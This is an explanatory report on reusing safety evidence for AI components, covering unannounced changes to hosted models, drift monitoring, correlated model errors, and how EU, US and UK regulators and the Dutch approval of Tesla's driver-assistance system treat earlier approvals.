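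According to the *Change Log* of the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026), customers who requested "deepseek-v4-flash" received a preview model from April, a retrained version from 31 July, and a different model, V4.1 Flash, from 10 September. A customer who changed nothing would have used three models under one name in less than two months. On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) also announced that requests for another model, V4 Pro, would go to V4.1 Flash from 14 September, but it dropped this plan in response to user demand. DeepSeek published all these changes, but four days' notice of the V4 Pro change would have been too short for customers to repeat a safety evaluation.

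Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released Claude model. Requests to the model fail once it is retired. Customers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 received notice on 30 September 2026 and lost access to the model on 30 November. For safety evidence, a failed request is better than a silent substitution, because the product can't continue with an untested model. The integrator must still decide what the product does when requests fail.

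Sixty days may also be too short for an outside assessment. Anthropic publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, so an integrator can start testing a successor before the notice arrives. Some cloud platforms set their own dates, so customers who use Claude through one should check which dates apply to them. The successor may not support the old settings either. Anthropic's newer models reject non-default values of "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, so an integrator who tested an older model at a non-default temperature can't reproduce that configuration on them.

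### When a hosted model changes without notice

A pinned model name usually identifies the model's weights, but the supplier can still change the software and hardware that run them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the decline users were reporting. At the initial rate, a customer who sent 100 test requests would have had a 55% chance of hitting the fault at least once, assuming it occurred at random.

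Instructions that the supplier adds can have a similar effect. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed the models in its coding product to be less wordy. Combined with other changes to the instructions, this instruction made the models' code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

Integrators can watch for some changes cheaply. To generate text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Because these probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and flagged only shifts far outside a model's usual range.

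They found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the 189 services and seven of the ten providers. None were in OpenAI's 19 services. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed a change. Two said they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed.

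Hourly checks with this method would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In laboratory tests, the method was more sensitive than two much more expensive alternatives, although all three had difficulty detecting a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models, returned the probabilities the method needs. The method also doesn't show whether a change is harmful.

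The integrator has to test the component for what its own product needs. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends grouping tests by the risk they address and setting a separate pass mark for each group. For a coding assistant, the marks might be that 95% of the database code passes its tests, all structured data is in the right format, and no program fails a security test. A person reviews any update that misses one of these marks, even if its average score is high.

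In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, code for logins and databases was fairly stable, but structured data often changed. One model wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change, but identical prompts also gave different results from run to run, so the failure may have been chance. They ran each prompt three to five times, which is too few to check a 95% pass mark, since that takes 59 passes in a row by the bound in the previous section.

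When a check suggests that a hosted model has changed, the integrator should assume the tested configuration no longer exists. It can first restrict the product to tasks where mistakes do little harm, as RobotCorp planned to do with its coding agent. It can then ask the supplier what happened and rerun its tests at several times of day, because a fault may affect only some requests. If the tests pass, the integrator records the date and results as evidence for the new configuration. Lee and colleagues want such evidence to carry timestamps and links to earlier versions. If the tests fail, the integrator keeps the product restricted or switches it to another model that has already passed. An integrator that can't accept such interruptions should run a downloaded model on its own computers.

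### One fault in every product

Reuse also spreads faults. If the detection module misses people under blankets, it will miss them in every hospital that uses it. An integrator might add a second model as a backup, but that helps only if it detects the people the first one misses.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. An integrator who buys the two best models from different companies may therefore get less variety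 than expected.

Copies of one model overlap even more in their errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents that used the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By the usual formula, ten such forecasters are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent ones. Ten agents working together got 67.6% of the questions right, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, a difference that could be due to chance.

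*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such comparisons depend on what we expect from independent models. If some questions are hard for everyone, two models will both fail on them even if they have nothing in common. This matters if we want to know whether the models copied one another, but much less if one model is a backup for the other. The patient under the blanket is in danger whether both models miss him because they shared training data or because blankets are hard to see through.

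These studies tested language models on questions and forecasts, so their percentages don't apply to cameras. The hospital company needs to measure how often the backup misses the people the module misses, which it can do by collecting scenes where the module failed and recreating them in front of the backup. Suppose each misses 1 person in 1,000 when tested alone. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1 person in a million. If the backup misses 30% of the people the module misses, both will miss 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times as many. A laser scanner that misses 1 person in 100 would be a better backup if it also missed no more than 1 in 100 of the people the module misses, because both would then miss at most 1 person in 100,000.

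When products share a component, a fault found in one can also prompt a fix in the others. In 2025, Anthropic traced one of three faults in its models to a compiler, the program that translates code for its chips. It first saw the effect in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the code change that had triggered it. User reports about Opus 3 then matched the same fault, so Anthropic reversed the change for that model too, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution.

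A rough calculation suggests how large this benefit could be. Suppose 100 hospitals each have 500 encounters a day, and the module has a fault that causes one miss in 100,000 encounters. A single hospital would see a miss about every 200 days, but the 100 together would see one about every two days. If the supplier fixed the fault 30 days after the first miss, there would be about 16 misses. If each hospital instead used a different module with its own equally rare fault, every supplier would have to wait for its own first miss, and the total would be about 115. But this assumes that somebody notices and reports every miss. If nobody does, no fault gets fixed and the number of misses is the same in both cases.

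A bad update reverses the advantage. If it makes the module miss 1 person in 100 and reaches all 100 hospitals overnight, it will cause about 500 misses on the first day. A supplier that starts with one hospital limits this to about five, provided a separate sensor or a member of staff notices the misses before the update goes further. Anthropic also releases changes to small groups first, but the 2025 faults still reached its customers. An integrator can protect itself by waiting a few weeks before installing an update that isn't urgent, but only if other customers install it first and report problems.

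## What regulators accept from an earlier approval

An approval can become valid in a new country without any tests there, but a sound test result may have no legal weight for a new product. The hospital company therefore has to check the law as well as the evidence. It needs to know whether it may reuse earlier evidence, who is legally responsible for the finished product, and which changes require a new assessment.

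### EU product law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including AI safety components in products that need an outside assessment before sale. These duties don't apply yet because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported on 29 July that the amendments were in force. The duties will apply to stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, and VdA, a Portuguese law firm, notes that this later date also covers safety components.

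Under Article 25 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, a manufacturer that sells a product under its own name with a high-risk AI safety component inside counts as the component's "provider", the party with the main legal duties. The hospital company would therefore be responsible for the detection module almost as if it had trained the network itself. The two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give, and a declaration of conditions could form part of that agreement. Suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A robot maker that downloads a free detector therefore has the same duties as the hospital company but no right to the supplier's help.

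The Act doesn't forbid reusing test results, but Article 10 requires training and testing data to take account of the specific setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. For example, pictures of warehouse aisles would be unlikely to meet that requirement for a system used in a hospital.

A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. The 2024 text defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining the module on hospital pictures would probably qualify if the provider had not planned for it. The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, so an integrator could alter it without changing the model's weights. The hospital robot is a new product and needs its own assessment anyway, so the definition matters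 more for later updates.

The robot maker has an earlier deadline under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, about 18 months before the AI Act's duties for products. The regulation treats software sold separately to perform a safety function as a safety component in its own right. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety components using machine learning need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. In one permitted procedure, the notified body examines a sample of the product and its documents, and the manufacturer then vouches that every later copy matches the sample.

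This comes close to a legal certificate for an AI component. The supplier could obtain one for the detection module and show it to every customer, although each robot maker would still have to assess the risks of its complete machine. The regulation is less clear about which modules need the certificate. It refers to components with "self-evolving behaviour", a term that Locherer and colleagues say neither law explains. A network whose weights never change after training doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense, so a supplier might argue that the rule doesn't apply to it.

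Locherer and colleagues also describe how the AI Act's checks would be added to those for machinery, but their description is based on the law before the July amendments. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the amendments also clarify how the Act interacts with the rules for particular products. A robot maker should therefore use the amended text to determine what each law covers.

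### "Similarly safe or safer" general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". Their developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, although following it is not conclusive proof. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a developer to skip some of the work on a new model by comparing it with an earlier one.

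The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. Four risks are always on the list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The earlier model can serve as a "safe reference model" for one of these risks under three conditions:

1. The model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
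2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For anyone else's, the developer needs all the information a full assessment would take, including the weights.
3. There is no other reasonable ground to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

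1. The developer has looked for ways in which the new model could cause the harm and foresees none that differ materially from those of the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks. The developer may disregard a negligible margin of error, and small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, for example in their design, tendencies or safeguards, could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think the risk is higher.

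The developer must leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know about either model, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. In return, it doesn't need to have independent evaluators test the new model for that risk before release, or give outside researchers free access afterwards. If the new model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the updated report it would otherwise have to submit every six months for its most capable models.

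Lower scores count as safer because these benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, such as finding ways into a computer system. The rule would not work for the detection module, where a lower score means more missed patients. Even for language models, the scores cover only part of the comparison. A developer might offer a large model only through its own servers, then publish a smaller one for anyone to download. The smaller model may score lower on every benchmark, but users could remove its safeguards. The Code lists how a developer releases a model as a source of risk, so this difference should count under the third condition.

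A reference model can lose its status, for instance after a serious incident. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. The second model may stay on the market in the meantime, as long as its developer still has grounds to consider its risks acceptable. It is unclear from the Code whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of small permitted increases in risk could add up to a large one.

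A developer may have to update its assessment after further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, or a material change in how customers build the model into their systems. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the updated assessment before releasing the changed model. This requirement fits the evidence that a scaffold can alter a model's safety scores. But the duty falls on the model's developer, who may not know what a particular customer has built.

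Integrators gain little from this provision. It lets a developer reuse its own evidence about severe harms, and the chapter doesn't cover products that other companies build. Integrators may get less information than before, because the Code doesn't require a developer to publish a summary of its report on a model that is similarly safe or safer.

### One foundation model in several medical devices

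Aidoc, an Israeli company, sells software that looks for urgent findings in CT scans and alerts radiologists to them. It bases several products on one foundation model, a large model trained as a starting point for more specialised ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears each device that uses this model rather than approving the model itself.

In May 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared Aidoc's software for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. In January 2026, it cleared a device that looks for 11 findings in the chest, abdomen and pelvis, and on 26 March the FDA (2026) cleared one for four more, including a collapsed lung and a dislocated shoulder. Aidoc also needed clearance for a new version of its rib-fracture software, rebuilt on the foundation model.

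Aidoc submitted both 2026 devices through a route called 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. It compared both with the aortic dissection software, partly because all three used modules fine-tuned from a locked foundation model. The earlier clearance helped Aidoc use the simpler route, but it didn't replace any accuracy tests. Aidoc tested each of the four new findings on 280 scans. In the test for a collapsed lung, 134 scans showed the condition, and the software flagged 127 of them (94.8%).

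Aidoc saved work by using the same scans for several findings. The four sets of 280 contained only 772 different scans. For the device with 11 findings, Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2026), a copy of the FDA's letter and summary, gives 1,769 different scans instead of 3,080. Sharing scans is reasonable because each finding still has its own result, although a fault that affected a few unusual scans could show up in several results at once.

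The FDA can find two devices equivalent even if their performance differs. The four-finding device took 50 seconds on average to send an alert, compared with 11 seconds for the aortic dissection software. Aidoc argued that both warn the radiologist within minutes, and the FDA accepted the device. A 50-second delay would rule out a module that has to stop a robot. The radiology software never removes a scan from the queue or moves one down, and a radiologist still reads every scan. A miss therefore leaves the patient no worse off than without the software, unless the radiologist has come to rely on its alerts.

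Reusing paperwork can repeat its mistakes. The conclusion of Aidoc's summary for the four-finding device describes the software as looking for incidental pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung), which isn't one of the four findings. The same phrase appears in Aidoc's summary for a device that looks for free gas in the abdomen, so it was presumably left over from an earlier application. The error did no harm here, but a wrong condition of use could be copied in the same way.

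The device manufacturer is responsible for the finished device, and in these cases Aidoc was also the model's developer. If another company built a device on Aidoc's model, that company would need its own clearance. The FDA lets a supplier file confidential information in a device master file, which other companies can cite in their applications with the supplier's permission. The agency reviews the file only as part of an application that cites it, and doesn't approve the file itself.

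### Planning changes in advance

Retraining can require another clearance even if the device's purpose stays the same. Aidoc retrained its software for detecting free gas in the abdomen, which the FDA had cleared years before. The old and new versions were identical in most respects, according to the clearance summary (FDA, 2025), but Aidoc still submitted a new application, with results from 394 scans at six US sites. The review took 38 days, according to *K253265 BriefCase-Triage*, a page in a database of clearances.

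The same page shows that the new clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which may make the next retraining easier. Manufacturers otherwise have to file a new submission for each significant change to a device, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. With a plan, the FDA reviews the intended changes as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes these plans as particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time.

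According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and their likely effects. For example, a maker of scan-reading software might plan to retrain its model every six months on scans from new machines. It could commit to testing each version on 400 scans that the developers have never seen, and to releasing that version only if it finds at least as many cases as the last one. A plan can't cover a new intended use, so adding software that diagnoses patients would need a new submission.

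The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. It doesn't create legally enforceable duties, as the US law firm Knobbe Martens notes. The EU AI Act's definition of substantial modification similarly excludes changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment. In both systems, the regulator approves the test beforehand instead of reviewing the new version. This is safe only if the test would catch a bad update. A test on 400 scans could reveal a large drop in accuracy, but would probably miss a new fault that affects one patient in a thousand.

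### Certified parts in UK identity services

Digital identity services let people prove who they are online, for instance to an employer. Their providers often buy parts from other companies, such as a biometric liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph or mask. Under the UK's trust framework for these services, a supplier can have such a part certified separately as a "component service".

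According to a government blog post, *Do I have to use a certified component in my service? (2025)*, an approved auditor assessing a larger service can rely on a component's certificate and do less work on that part, or sometimes none. The certification process discourages auditors from repeating recent evaluations. A company may also use an uncertified component, but the auditor then has to check whether the component meets the rules.

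The complete service still needs its own certificate. It has to meet all the framework's rules, including those a liveness supplier can't meet for it, such as the rules on fraud, personal data and complaints. It also has to use the component sensibly, for example by limiting attempts. Suppose a liveness check wrongly accepts 1 in 100 fake faces and each attempt is independent. A fraudster then has a roughly 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of getting through an app that allows ten attempts, but only about a 3% chance with an app that uses the same check and allows three.

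This arrangement goes further than the others in accepting a component's certificate in place of new tests. It can do so partly because the context varies little. Most users hold a phone in front of their face, every service works under the same framework, and fraudsters use similar tricks against all of them. Its main weakness is that evaluations become outdated as convincing fake video gets easier to make. The blog post sets no limit on how old a recent evaluation can be, unlike the smart-card rules on attack results.

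### A car approval that stops at the border

For most car parts, one EU country's authority tests the part against common rules, and the other countries accept the result. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets one country make an exception for driver-assistance features that go beyond those rules. heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* describes a recent case.

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system that Tesla then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It can steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and the driver remains responsible. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands. Other EU member states could recognise it, but recognition was not automatic (Electrek, *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands*, 2026). The news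 site heise expected drivers would probably have to switch the system off when they left the country. Ford had earlier used the same route, Article 39, for a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

Other countries followed one by one. Finland approved the system in November, according to Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026). Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*, counted 12 of the 27 member states after Italy's endorsement later that month. EU-wide approval requires a majority of member states to vote in favour in a committee. Germany's transport minister supports EU-wide approval, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026). The vote may take place on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) by ETSC, a European road-safety group. Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*,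 reports that the European Commission wants further safety changes before any such approval.

The system has changed since April. It could originally exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, but in November RDW approved a reduction to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In a 50 km/h zone, this lowered its maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. Any country that recognised the approval before that change had accepted the 50% margin. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving because regulators were concerned about the old name, according to Faisal (2026), *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*.

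#### What recognition says about the roads

When a car crosses from the Netherlands into a country that hasn't recognised the approval, its legal status changes immediately, but the risk over the next kilometre is much the same. If the committee votes in favour, the system will become legal on icy roads in the north and mountain roads in the south on the same day, without any new evidence of how it handles them.

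The evidence behind the Dutch approval included 18 months of testing, data from 1.6 million kilometres on European roads, and checks against more than 400 requirements, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026). If the system had caused no serious crash over that distance, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that it causes at most one in about 530,000 kilometres, or about 35 years of driving for a typical motorist. That bound is fairly weak for a system that may be used in hundreds of thousands of cars. It also treats all the roads as one context and assumes that the software did not change during the 18 months. The bound would be weaker still for any one country or kind of weather.

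Tesla has a far longer record in the United States, and its announcement of the Dutch approval mentioned billions of kilometres. RDW explains that the US and European versions are not comparable because cars in Europe run different software with different functions. In the terms used for AI components, the US record is for a different configuration.

A country deciding whether to recognise the approval doesn't have to repeat all the testing. It could check how many of the 1.6 million kilometres were driven on roads like its own, then test the conditions they didn't cover, such as its road signs, tram crossings or snow. The law lets it recognise the approval without these checks, which can be reasonable because the driver is there as a safeguard. But people in every country find it hard to supervise a system that is nearly always right, so the Dutch tests of how the car monitors its driver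 may be the most reusable evidence.

### The rules side by side

| Rules | Use of earlier evidence | Who answers for the result | What leads to a new assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, products | Allowed if the data suits the new setting | The product's manufacturer | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose |
| EU Code of Practice | Comparison with an earlier model can replace some outside testing | The model's developer, for the model only | A material change in abilities, tools or use, or a serious incident |
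| US medical devices | An earlier device can serve as the comparison; new findings need new results | The device's manufacturer | A significant change outside an authorised plan |
| UK digital identity | The auditor can rely on the component's certificate | The identity service | The component's evaluation is no longer recent |
| EU vehicles, Article 39 | Other countries can recognise the approval without new tests | The manufacturer for the system, the driver for the driving | A change to the approved system |

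A component's approval alone does not make the finished product acceptable in any of these cases. The rules differ in how much an assessor may skip. The UK auditor may skip the component entirely, while the FDA wanted new accuracy results for every finding, even from one company using one foundation model.

### Should the law certify AI components?

Lawmakers could go further and create a certificate for AI components that every assessor has to accept. The practical reason is a shortage of assessors. Locherer and colleagues mention a possible lack of notified bodies for AI safety components, and say that those bodies still have no accepted, systematic way to assess these components. Demand for assessments may also rise quickly. Aidoc claims that foundation models shorten the development of new products from years to weeks. If 50 robot makers each needed four person-months of outside assessment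 for the same module, the total would be 200 person-months. With a shared certificate, one full assessment of four person-months, plus one person-month for each maker's own context, would total 54.

An official assessor may also see more than a customer would. Under the AI Act, a notified body can examine a system's training data, demand further tests and, if necessary, get access to the model. A supplier is unlikely to let 50 customers do the same, since some may be competitors. If an authority found a serious fault, it could withdraw one certificate and alert everyone who relied on it.

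The main objection is that a learnt component has no full specification to certify. Because of this "semantic gap", Locherer and colleagues consider a checklist of requirements insufficient and want a structured argument for the particular use. A certificate without that argument would be easy to check but might mean very little, while including the argument would tie the certificate to one context and remove most of the promised savings.

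A legal certificate could also lead integrators to skip their own tests, much as the name "Full Self-Driving" might lead a driver to trust a car too much. After an accident, the supplier could blame the integrator for breaching a condition of the certificate, and the integrator could cite the certificate in its defence. The EU avoids part of this dispute by holding the product's manufacturer responsible in any case. Suppliers might delay fixing faults if each fix put the certificate at risk, although a change plan approved in advance would reduce that risk. If only two or three modules had certificates, most robots would use one of them, and robots with the same module would fail to detect the same people.

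These objections matter less the more a regulator can standardise the context. Regulators can largely do this for liveness checks, and the UK scheme seems a sensible model for other narrow functions that work in much the same way everywhere. For person detection, a certificate might cover one class of machine, such as slow robots with a separate sensor that stops them before contact. It should include a declaration of conditions with an expiry date, and robot makers should still have to test the complete machine. For general-purpose language models, the evidence anyone can produce at present falls far short of supporting a certificate of overall safety. A statement that a named version lacks a particular dangerous ability would be easier to defend and useful to many customers.

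Such a certificate could also depend on how the component performs in use. Locherer and colleagues suggest watching a person detector for runs of missed detections and treating a run of five frames, for example, as a sign that the safety argument no longer holds. The regulator could make reporting these runs a condition of the certificate for every integrator, and could suspend the certificate if the runs became too frequent. This would work only in products with a second sensor that detects the people the module misses.
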